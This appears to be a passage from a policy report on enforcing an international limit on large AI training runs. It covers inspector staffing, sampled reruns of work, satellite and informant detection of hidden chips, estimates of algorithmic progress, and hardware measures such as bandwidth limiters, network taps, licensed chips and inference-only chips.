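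The objection to leaving small clusters in place is that a government could link them. If it linked 100 clusters of 100 chips without losing efficiency, it would have 10,000 chips and could break the cap in three days instead of 292. Slow connections would make such a run less efficient today, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a state might accept the lost efficiency and that methods for training over slow connections are improving. A treaty that left small clusters in place would need some other way to prevent their combined use, such as limits on the bandwidth between them.

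Consolidation gives each government larger sites, which can break the cap faster. It also takes time. The articles allow 120 days for all clusters, but the schedule in the draft's appendix takes two years to bring the smallest ones under monitoring. Monitoring starts on day 1 at sites with more than 10,000 chips, then extends to those with more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100. Some chips may also have to wait for new buildings.

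The first ten days would be the hardest to staff. In the model, 920 sites have more than 1,000 chips, and putting 8.4 people at each would require about 7,700 people by day 10. The UN had just over 100 people on site in Iraq, after nearly three years of preparation. Scher and colleagues want governments to train staff and locate the largest clusters before the treaty takes effect, but a treaty signed hurriedly after a crisis might not leave time for that.

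### Recruiting people whom both sides accept

Money would probably not be the main obstacle. Paying 16,800 people $130,000 each, the top of the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for international weapons inspectors, would cost $2.2 billion a year. Paying them $500,000 each, the low end for a senior engineer at a leading AI company, would cost $8.4 billion. Even a year of the higher payroll would be less than 1% of the value of the chips they were watching, which is about $1.2 trillion at the earlier price of $40,000 each. However, the technical body's budget would come entirely from the council's members, at first just two governments, and either could leave it short of money.

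Most of the staff would check seals, count racks and watch screens, so they would not need to be AI researchers. Others would need to be able to read training code, and people with that skill are scarce. If 1% of the world's chips were busy with permitted runs that need approval, and the average run took 10^23 FLOP, there would be about 37,000 such runs a year. If an American and a Chinese inspector each spent a week on every run, the work would occupy about 1,600 people. Scher and colleagues estimate that all the leading AI companies together have around 5,000 research staff. The draft allows the technical body to reduce the work by approving routine kinds of training in advance.

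The treaty would also create a supply of qualified inspectors by ending the jobs of many AI researchers. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Hiring former AI researchers as inspectors would have a similar benefit, because the coalition would know where they were and what they were doing. But someone who had spent years at one company might still own its shares or have friends there, so the coalition would have to be careful about where it sent them.

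The draft lets the United States and China watch each other, so it does not depend on finding neutral inspectors. Each country would also run its own verification effort with its intelligence agencies. If each wanted its own people in both posts at every site, the number of employees would double, to 33,600 for 1,000 sites. The number would not rise if Americans covered only Chinese sites and the Chinese covered only American ones, but both governments would probably insist on watching the sites in other countries too.

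Challenge inspections have a stricter rule, under which both the accuser and the accused must approve the team's members. This protects the host from spies but also lets it reject the most capable inspectors, as Iran did in 2023. A permanent list of inspectors whom both sides had approved in advance would help, as long as neither side could remove a name once an inspection had been called.

### What the inspectors would learn

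Inspectors can count chips without learning much that is secret, but to find out what the chips are doing, they need information that the host wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures a model's code and weights will be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. The objection to such inspections is that every check that makes cheating harder also helps inspectors spy, so the countries with the most to hide will refuse the checks that matter.

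The draft offers some protection. Inspectors could read training data only under supervision, the host would log what they looked at, and they could not take any storage device out of the building. But they could still remember an algorithm, and the technical body would have to give the American and Chinese governments everything it received or produced, unfiltered. A French or British company would therefore reveal its work to both governments, while its own government would have no right to the same information.

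Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. That may be the only way to get governments to sign, but it would reduce access to the sites where a state could most easily hide a violation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal treatment could also make the agreement look unfair.

A halt in AI development would make some secrets less valuable, since nobody could lawfully use a stolen training method in a large run. Those secrets would regain their value immediately if the treaty collapsed, and both governments would probably plan for that.

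Developers could reveal less if inspectors monitored the chips from outside, measuring how much power they draw and how much data they exchange. On its own, this monitoring is easy to defeat. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, that a developer could make training look like ordinary use of a finished model by running the training 20% slower. They propose letting inspectors read the code once while instruments record readings from the approved work. Afterwards, the inspectors would watch only the instruments and ask to see the code again if the readings changed. This would work best at a site that runs the same model for months, because a company that updated its software every week would have to show its code nearly every week.

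Another approach is to account for a site's computing time. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for enough of the month, too little time is left for a forbidden run. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 10% of a month's capacity, so inspectors would have to confirm how more than 90% of it was used. At a site with 100,000, they would have to confirm more than 99%.

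That level of accuracy is difficult even with an honest host. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so in an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run that a company reports as 10^25 FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10^25. The unreported 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough for five forbidden runs.

Inspectors could check the work without reading it by having parts of it repeated in a data centre that both sides trust. The host would keep an encrypted record of each job, including the code, the data, the random numbers used and regular copies of the model. Inspectors would choose short stretches at random, and the trusted data centre would rerun them and report only whether the results matched. Requiring every run to start from random values that inspectors could check would also make it harder for a developer to pass off one large run as several small ones.

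A modest number of samples could be enough. Suppose inspectors test k random samples of a site's work each day, and the host hides a forbidden run among its permitted jobs. The chance of catching it before it finishes is at least

P = 1 − e^(−k × t)

where t is again the time in days that the site would need if it used all its chips. The result doesn't depend on how thinly the host spreads the run. Hiding it in a tenth of the work makes each sample ten times less likely to hit it, but the run then takes ten times as long. At a site with 10,000 H100s, one sample a day gives a chance of about 95%. A site with a million would need about 100 a day, and the whole world about 3,000. This assumes that the results come back quickly and that a false record never passes the test, which researchers have not yet established.

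The hardest part is building a data centre that two rivals trust with their most valuable code. Each would suspect the other of tampering with the chips, and existing chips are probably not secure against a determined state. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that a trusted centre would take one to six years to develop. As a stopgap, they suggested relying on staff who stay on site and have little contact with the outside world. These staff would be even more isolated than the inspectors at Votkinsk, who could write home freely. Few people would accept such a posting for long, so the rotation factor would rise.

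## Finding hidden chips as the compute needed falls

Checks such as rerunning samples of a site's work do nothing about chips that a government keeps off the register. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that a compute limit would break down here first. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, and start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. They divide enforcement into three tasks:

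- keeping monitored chips compliant, so that no declared site runs a forbidden job;
- controlling new chips, so that each one goes from the factory to a monitored site;
- finding hidden capacity that already exists.

They sorted the measures in eight earlier proposals, including MIRI's draft treaty and the RAND working paper, under these headings. They found 15 kinds of measure for monitored chips, 11 for new chips and only 8 for hidden capacity. For each task, they then asked whether the measures would still work as the number of chips needed for a violation fell.

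Authorities can cut the power to monitored sites as a last resort, and this works as well on 100 chips as on 100,000. Governments could also halt the production of new chips, because so few companies are involved. But authorities can't cut the power to a building they haven't found, and small buildings are harder to find than large ones.

This ranking covers only technical feasibility. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out the first two tasks properly, and they don't consider law, commerce or sovereignty. In Iran, inspectors knew where the main enrichment plants were but still lost access to them. Finding hidden capacity is therefore the first task to fail only if the host country lets the rest of the system work.

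If governments control new chips, the hidden stock can only shrink, but it would shrink slowly. At the 5% yearly failure rate assumed earlier, about 60% of the hidden chips would still work after ten years.

### Chips of unknown ownership

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, counted 20.2 million AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use this count, think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

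The "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips would be different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

A chip whose owner is missing from Epoch AI's list isn't necessarily hidden, because the "other" owners include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, and laboratories with supercomputers, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. But knowing a chip's owner doesn't reveal its location. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located the data centres that house 15% of the total. By 3 December 2026 it had located 46% of the world's AI compute (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), according to its *Methodology*. Most of the remainder is probably in ordinary commercial data centres, whose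 owners would declare them under a treaty.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is too low if a government hides chips with their owners' help, since the government could tell a well-known company to leave 100,000 chips off its declaration. The world also has many more chips now, as computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate the total would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the same unaccounted-for share would be 2.5 million. The previous section's staffing model assumed a total of 30 million, so its estimates would rise by about two-thirds.

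Estimates of China's share also vary. Epoch AI calculated from sales that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Its later study of customs records suggests that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. The two studies cover different periods and count different things, so both could be right. But the gap between them is about 5% of 20 million, or a million H100-equivalents, and negotiators would have to settle a gap that large before agreeing on what China should declare.

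### What a search can find

Data centres give off heat, so their cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes them in satellite pictures. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment by size.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | What is visible | Chance of finding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | High, and the site would be difficult to hide |
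| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusual for a building of its size | Good, unless someone hides it deliberately |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | Very poor |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), their summary of the paper, that a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

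That number relies on one small study, as they acknowledge. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it's unclear where in that range detection starts to fail. Intelligence agencies may also do better than one researcher with public images.

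However, Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside, although it expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter. The limit also applies to heat rather than computation, so if a future chip did twice as much work per watt, a 10 MW site would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents.

False alarms could be as much of a problem as missed sites. If a country had 100,000 buildings of a plausible size and the software wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 1,000 false leads. At the draft treaty's 20 challenge inspections a year, visiting them all would take 50 years, so inspectors would need other evidence to shorten the list.

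Electricity records could help if the power companies cooperate. A steady 10 MW load stands out, but many factories and cryptocurrency mines have one too. A data centre drawing 100 kW looks like any of millions of American businesses. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warned in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that rough energy measurements might catch only large violations.

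Detection by informants depends less on the size of the building, though a small site has fewer people who could report it. If we assume each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting the site in a given year, a site known to 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure within a year. A site known to 20 has an 18% chance and needs ten years to reach 87%. Informants therefore become more useful the longer a limit lasts, but a training run may finish before anyone comes forward.

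All this is harder if a state is actively hiding its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in that case, and they say the uncertainty is large. A government joining a treaty would have to accept some chance that a rival had such a site from the first day.

### How fast the compute needed falls

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If the compute needed falls by a factor g each year, a tenfold fall takes

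t = log 10 / log g years

If the compute needed for a dangerous run falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in about 25 months when g is 3, 15 months when g is 6, and 10 months when g is 16. The smallest site that searchers need to find shrinks at the same rate. If a dangerous run needs 10,000 chips today and g is 3, it will need about 1,100 in two years, and satellites are little help in finding a site that small.

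Researchers usually estimate g by choosing a level of capability and finding the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to check a statistical model. The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about 3, and it covers only pretraining, for models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, also citing a 2024 study.

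*The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about 3 by a different method, which measures the fall in the price of running open models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds data and model size fixed and gets only about 1.6.

The highest estimates come from recent models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes training after pretraining. Its median estimate across capability levels is 16× per year, and its weighted average is 60×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× per year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

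| Estimate | Value of g | What it measures | Time for a tenfold fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach | 1.6 | Better algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 59 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | Pretraining compute, 2012 to 2023 | 25 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | Prices of running open models, adjusted for hardware | 25 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | Compute for equivalent performance | 40 to 15 months |
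| Epoch AI | 10 | Best guess for all training compute | 12 months |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | Matching an earlier model's capability, 2023 to 2025 | 10 to 7 months |

None of these numbers is very reliable. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so some trend lines have only a few data points. Published estimates for pretraining alone range from about 1.1 to 300, according to Epoch AI. A model can also score well on a benchmark because its developer trained it for that benchmark, which makes progress look faster than it is.

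### Would it keep falling during a pause?

These estimates all come from years when developers were building ever larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the progress depended on that growth. It attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to a new model design (the Transformer) and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more in larger runs. In one comparison, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

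If that pattern holds, a cap on large runs would also slow g, and a violator with a small hidden site would gain less from new methods than the estimates imply. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the study extrapolated from there to 10^23. Epoch AI also points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data explains this more easily. People could keep improving data during a pause on large runs.

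Some of that data comes from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation requires an existing teacher, and during a pause nobody should have the dangerous model that a violator wants to build. The MIRI estimate measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached, so g is probably below 16 for the first violator. If someone built a dangerous model and others could train on its outputs, the higher figures would become more plausible.

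A pause might also speed up research on efficiency by freeing researchers and chips for small experiments. Scher and Thiergart warn that AI systems could do more of this work themselves. A report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that the difficulty of dividing up and recombining work might hold back even millions of automated researchers. It seems reasonable to plan for a g between 3 and 6, and to treat 16 as a bad case.

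### Six months, two years and ten years

A violator with a fixed number of hidden chips can start training now or wait for better methods. Suppose a run would take D years with today's methods. If the violator waits s years before starting, the run finishes after

T = s + D / g^s years

The best plan is often to wait, because methods improve faster than a small site can work. As long as D × ln g is greater than 1, the earliest finish is

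T = (1 + ln(D × ln g)) / ln g

If a dangerous model would need 10^27 FLOP today, the example figure from the previous section, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take 7.9 years to train it. The next table gives the earliest the violator could finish, in years from the start of the limit, if it has access to every improvement.

| Hidden H100s | No progress | g = 1.6 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
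| 1,000 | 79 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

On these assumptions, a six-month limit is safe from hidden sites of up to 100,000 chips. Governments could rely on satellites and existing intelligence, and spend most of their effort on the declared sites. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that 10^27 FLOP are needed. If 10^25 FLOP were enough, 10,000 hidden chips could finish in 29 days.

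The margin is much narrower for a two-year limit. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would finish in the first year at any speed of progress, so governments would have to be confident that none existed. A site with 10,000 chips would finish almost a year after the limit ended if g is 3, but at about the time it ended if g is 6. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve D and shorten the time when g is 6 to about 1.7 years. Governments would therefore need to find sites around or somewhat below the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable, and find them early.

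Over ten years, 1,000 hidden chips would be enough at every rate of progress in the table. If g stayed at 3, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 59,000, and 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, could do the run in about a month. If g were 6, one H100 could do it in half a day. An error in the estimated danger level would make little difference. If a dangerous model needed 100 times more compute than assumed, the 10,000-chip site would finish about four years later at a g of 3, still well within the decade.

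The four proposals that ban training runs above a set size put the threshold between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. A low cap leaves more time at declared sites, because governments can wait longer before lowering it. If dangerous training now takes 10^27 FLOP, a cap of 10^24 stays below the amount needed for about six years when g is 3. A low cap does much less against hidden sites, where nobody enforces it.

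One successful violation would also make the search far harder. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors could not confirm that every copy of the model was gone, so the authorities would have to control clusters of a few chips or accept that people were using it.

### Could governments slow the research?

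Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, expects that holding back AI for more than a few months would require some restrictions on research as well as compute. The table above suggests that if restrictions cut g from 6 to 1.6, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need 4.9 years instead of 2.0. Cutting g only to 2.4 would give 3.3 years. Even if research stopped altogether, the same site would finish in 7.9 years. A ten-year limit would therefore need both very slow research and hidden sites no larger than about 1,000 chips, which would be hard to enforce with police and satellites.

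The best argument for restrictions is that the outcome depends on how fast the violator's own methods improve. If everyone else stopped publishing, a secret programme would have to rely on its own staff for discoveries. Barnett adds that relatively few people can advance the most capable models, so other governments might notice if a state recruited them. The interviews in the draft treaty would make it easier to spot researchers who disappeared.

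Compliance would be difficult to check because researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, and a state with classified programmes could not easily prove that none of them was working on AI. If AI systems could do the research, tracking human researchers would achieve much less.

It would also be hard to decide what to ban. Epoch AI thinks better data accounts for most of the recent progress. Cleaning a dataset or writing practice problems for a model is ordinary work at thousands of companies, much of it for harmless products. A ban on new algorithms would not cover this work, and extending the ban to improvements in data would restrict many businesses besides AI laboratories.

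Barnett rates progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method. This favours starting restrictions early. If g is 6 and governments wait a year, a hidden site will need only a sixth as much compute from then on, however strict the rules become. MIRI already wanted an early halt, so it has reason to emphasise the high estimates of g, but the argument also holds if g is 3.

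## Proposals that replace inspectors with hardware

Restricting research would require inspectors to monitor thousands of people as well as chips. Several proposals aim to reduce the work of inspection by limiting what the chips can do. Most rely on the difference between training a model and inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do other work. If hardware could block training but allow inference, governments could stop large training runs while companies continued to sell access to existing models.

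Of the four main designs, bandwidth limits are the closest to ready, followed by monitoring devices outside the chip, chips that need a periodic licence, and chips that can only run approved models.

### Bandwidth limits

During pretraining, many copies of a model process different parts of the data. After each step they exchange gradients, which are lists of small corrections with one number for every parameter. During inference, each copy answers questions without exchanging data with the others. A cap on the traffic between groups of chips could therefore stop large-scale pretraining while barely affecting inference.

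*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), published by MIRI, tests this idea. It first compares the traffic needed for training and inference with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients is 1.34 terabytes, so a group of chips that sends and receives a set every 10 seconds exchanges about 270 GB per second. A group of 72 chips doing inference might process 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) per chip per second, which comes to 1.4 MB per second. On these figures, training needs nearly 200,000 times as much traffic as inference.

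They then measured the traffic on a small cluster of two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
| --- | --- |
| Standard training of two small language models | 2 to 3 GB per second |
| Training with DiLoCo, a method that synchronises less often | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB per second |
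| Generating text | About 10 KB per second |

DiLoCo cut the total data exchanged from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts still triggered an alarm set to detect sustained traffic above 1 MB per second. If 1 MB per second were a hard limit, a single transfer of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take more than two weeks.

Loading the model onto the chips would take just as long, because the model is as large as its gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest, among other fixes, loading models through a server that the inspectors trust, so someone would have to approve each new model. The limit would also need adjusting. They estimate that a busy group of 72 chips produces 1.4 MB per second of legitimate traffic, which exceeds the limit that suited the test cluster. An essay called *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses figures for Google to estimate that a rack of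 100 H100-equivalents received about 20 KB per second on average, and suggests a cap of 100 KB per second. The right number depends on how much busier a site gets at peak times, and owners will argue for a generous allowance.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that installing the software would take an engineering team a couple of person-weeks. If each of the 920 sites with more than 1,000 chips in the earlier model needed two person-weeks, 184 people could equip them all in ten weeks. But in this version the owner's computers take and report the measurements, and an average developer could falsify them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore offer it as a confidence-building measure within one country, and they want secure versions and tests on realistic hardware before anyone relies on it. Rival states would need a sealed device that the owner doesn't control.

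Bandwidth limits may not stop reinforcement learning, the stage of training that OpenAI paused in 2026, because it needs less communication between groups of chips than pretraining does.

### Monitors outside the chip

A network tap copies the data that passes in and out of a group of chips. Inspectors can rerun samples of the recorded work and compare the outputs, as in the draft treaty's supporting research, but they can use the tap's record instead of relying on the host's. Two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototype taps, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. Amodo has also built a bandwidth limiter that sits on a separate networking processor.

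*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates five measures by whether governments could deploy them securely with a year's preparation.

| Measure | What it does | Ready within a year? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing fast cables | Cuts the high-speed links between racks | Yes |
| Bandwidth limiters | Cap the traffic at about 100 KB per second | Yes |
| Recomputing outputs | Confirms that a declared model produced the results | Probably |
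| Proof of work or memory | Shows that declared jobs account for nearly all of a site's capacity | Probably |
| Memory wipes | Regularly clear out anything except approved models | Perhaps impractical |

The essay concludes that the first two would not be enough alone. It calls for at least one of the other three, at an accuracy no prototype had reached when the essay was written. Existing systems for recomputing outputs fail to reproduce about 1% of them, partly because chips don't always give identical results for the same calculation. The essay's target is below 0.01%. A later note in the essay gives a more optimistic forecast, with prototypes of some of the stricter measures within months. Any one of these measures would probably work for at least a year, unless AI systems were already speeding up research on ways around them.

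Taps would change inspectors' work more than they would eliminate it. At 100 per rack, the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents in the world by the end of 2026 would fill 500,000 racks. If two people can fit and seal the devices on ten racks a day, about 900 people could finish in six months. Permanent posts would take about 28,000 people (the earlier figure for consolidated sites, scaled up to 50 million H100-equivalents).

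The number of inspectors needed afterwards depends on how often the devices raise false alarms. Suppose each alarm takes one person one day to resolve. If every rack raises one false alarm a year, the inspectorate needs about 2,300 people to deal with them. If every rack raises one a month, it needs about 27,000, and the devices save almost no labour. Evaluations of prototypes should therefore report how often they raise false alarms in a working data centre, as well as how many violations they catch.

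Inspectors would also still have to read the code of permitted training runs and look for cables that bypass the taps. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that if a model can do AI research, someone has to check that people aren't using it for research the agreement bans, because a list of matching outputs doesn't show how the model is being used.

### Chips that need a licence

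A chip could be designed to stop working unless it regularly received a new authorisation, a coded message that only the licensing body can produce. The fastest way to build this would be to change the firmware (the built-in low-level software) on chips that already have suitable security hardware. But someone with physical access to the chip might defeat the mechanism by attacking a single weak point.

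A more secure design would put thousands of small security blocks in each new chip. Each block would check the authorisation separately and stop essential operations if the authorisation had expired. If an attacker could disable any one block 99% of the time, and the attempts were independent, the chance of disabling a thousand blocks would be only about 1 in 23,000. The attempts might not be independent, since a flaw in the common design or a stolen signing key would defeat every block at once.

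Licences would mostly speed up the response to a violation, which someone would still have to detect first. Under the draft treaty's timetable, a site with 10,000 H100s could break the cap before inspectors arrived. If licences expired every day, the chips would stop within a day of a refusal to renew them, even if the host never let inspectors in.

The licence would also reverse the effect of a veto, which in the draft treaty's council protects a site. If every licence required both an American and a Chinese signature, either government could shut a site down by refusing to sign. That makes cheating harder, but it would also let either side shut down the other's economy in a dispute about something else, which is why Baker and colleagues were wary of such controls. A technical failure at the licensing body could have the same result. Perhaps only a few hundred people would guard the signing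 keys, but both governments would have to trust them more than they would trust any inspector.

None of this would help with the tens of millions of chips already in use that lack the security blocks. Governments would have to monitor those chips by other means until their owners gave them up.

### Chips that cannot train

The last design removes the ability to train. Training requires certain operations that inference doesn't, and a chip can make those operations impractical while still running inference efficiently. A stricter version permanently builds a single model into the silicon.

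Taalas, a company in Toronto, already makes a chip of the second kind. Its HC1 has a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits, according to the article *Hardwired*. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and uses about 200 watts. When the article appeared, nobody had published an independent test. Chinese researchers, some of them at the chip company Cambricon, proposed a similar processor in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025). If both countries could make such chips, neither would have to buy them from the other.

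Each HC1 chip holds only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. A single copy of DeepSeek-R1 would need about 84 chips, though a newer manufacturing process would reduce that number. The HC1 also has some rewritable memory for small adjustments to the model, so the model isn't completely fixed. Negotiators would have to decide whether a treaty should allow such adjustments.

Taalas can change the model built into its chip in roughly two months because it has to alter only two of about 100 metal layers, according to *AI baked into silicon*. A custom chip normally takes years to develop. But two months is a long time when companies keep replacing their models, and this has limited demand for such chips. A pause in training would remove that drawback, since the best approved model would stay the best for years.

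The two versions give different protection if a dangerous model already exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that governments would then have to focus on inference, because restrictions on training would come too late. A chip that is only prevented from training might still run a stolen copy of the dangerous model, while a chip with an approved model built into its circuits could not.

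Inspectors would move to the chip factories, where they would have to confirm that each plant made only approved designs. Someone would also have to decide which models to approve. There are far fewer leading chip factories than data centres, and even fewer companies that make the most advanced machines those factories use. *AI breakout time*, a blog post, says that transactions of $400 million are much easier to follow than transactions of $40,000.

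### The first months

A government that wanted a limit to start next month could not use most of this hardware. The AI Futures Project has also made proposals for that period. The first and simplest option in its *How to pace the US frontier*, which covers only the United States, is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. One way to enforce it is to require companies to devote all their computing power to inference for outside customers. The AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap until measures that would let some training resume are ready.

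Its international plan, *AI 2040*, follows the same order. According to Lui's *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (2026), the plan starts with checks that monitored chips run only inference. It later moves to verified training, which means checking that a training run stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. This is harder to do but would let some training continue. Lui supports work on inference-only checks but warns against devoting most of the technical and political effort to them. The warning seems right for a long-lasting limit, because a total ban on training would turn everyone with a harmless reason to train a model against the agreement, and their number would grow each year.

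But a rival government won't trust a company's claim that it is doing only inference. Barnett describes a last resort in which states switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. This check needs no new technology. Inspectors could seal the power connections and return occasionally, so the number of staff per site could be close to the IAEA's. However, the owners would lose all income from the chips, making this the most expensive option for as long as it lasts.

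Governments could reduce that cost by switching off only the chips that had been used for training. The AI Futures Project's stopgap would instead use those chips to serve customers, which brings in more money but gives inspectors far more running chips to watch. At the sites that stayed on, owners could replace the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 GB per second, with links of about 100 MB per second. Inspectors could check by sight that the fast cables were gone. The slower links would still be a hundred times faster than the 1 MB limit in the MIRI test, so they would hinder training but not rule it out.

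The other measure that could start quickly is to put inspectors inside the companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to frontier developers, along with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The inspectors would rely on monitoring systems that the companies already run. They could enforce rules that are hard to check with hardware, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research by themselves.

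Human inspection would not require a huge staff. If each of the two countries supplied one inspector for every ten of the roughly 5,000 researchers at the leading companies, 1,000 inspectors would be at work at a time, and rotating them would double the staff to 2,000. The drawback is a loss of secrecy, because inspectors would see far more than any tap records. Both governments might accept this for a few months in an emergency, but it's hard to imagine them accepting it for ten years.

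In the first weeks, a limit would depend on switched-off chips, unplugged cables and people inside the companies. Software limits on bandwidth could follow within about three months. Sealed limiters and taps would take about a year from the decision to build them, and new kinds of chips would probably take several. A six-month limit would end before any of the secure hardware arrived, unless governments had ordered it in advance. In a two-year limit, devices could take over much of the enforcement work in the second year. Governments could order the taps and train installers a year before signing, without an agreement with anyone, and this would help more than most design improvements.

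### The hardwired pause

The most ambitious plan, a "hardwired pause", would change the chips themselves. A group of researchers proposed it in a working paper published in early October 2026. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and a co-author, summarised the plan for a general audience in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger 2026). He proposes halting production of chips that can train AI models and making inference-only chips instead. Three of his co-authors, professors at Berkeley, wrote in Mint that such a pause could last "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient.

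Once enough inference-only chips were available, governments would phase out older chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. Some training chips could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research that others could observe.

If factories kept up their 2026 output, phasing out the existing chips would take a bit over a year and a half. At the growth rate given earlier, about 31 million of the 50 million H100-equivalents expected by the end of 2026 will have been added during that year. The phase-out could be shorter, because owners wouldn't need to replace the chips they had used for training. But it could start only after companies had designed inference-only chips for large models and switched the factories over. If that took another 18 months (an assumption), inspectors and taps would have to cover the existing chips for about three years.

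Phasing out the old chips would also require destroying them or storing them under seal, since most would still work after ten years. At the earlier price of $40,000 each, 50 million H100-equivalents cost $2 trillion. Their value falls every year, but owners would want compensation for whatever remained. The plan's main economic advantage over Barnett's last resort is that it spares owners an immediate shutdown.

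The statistician William Fithian, one of the Berkeley authors, argued in an interview with Nautilus that the scale of frontier training makes cheating difficult. OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model. Hiding a training run that large would be hard for China, which he says has less hardware in total than OpenAI. He also expects investigators to find nearly all existing chips, because a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment records the purchase and reports it to the tax authorities. Krueger estimates that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of those chips.

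Tax records are good evidence about honest businesses, but they are much less useful against a government that is hiding chips, because the tax office works for that government. Even accounting for 99.9% of chips may not be enough for a decade. The missing 0.1% of 50 million would be 50,000 H100-equivalents, and in the worst case one government has all of them. Assuming that a model well beyond Astra would take 300,000 chips one year to train with today's methods, the waiting formula in the previous section implies that this government could finish training one in about 2.6 years if the compute needed falls threefold each year (g = 3), and in 4.3 years if g is 1.6.

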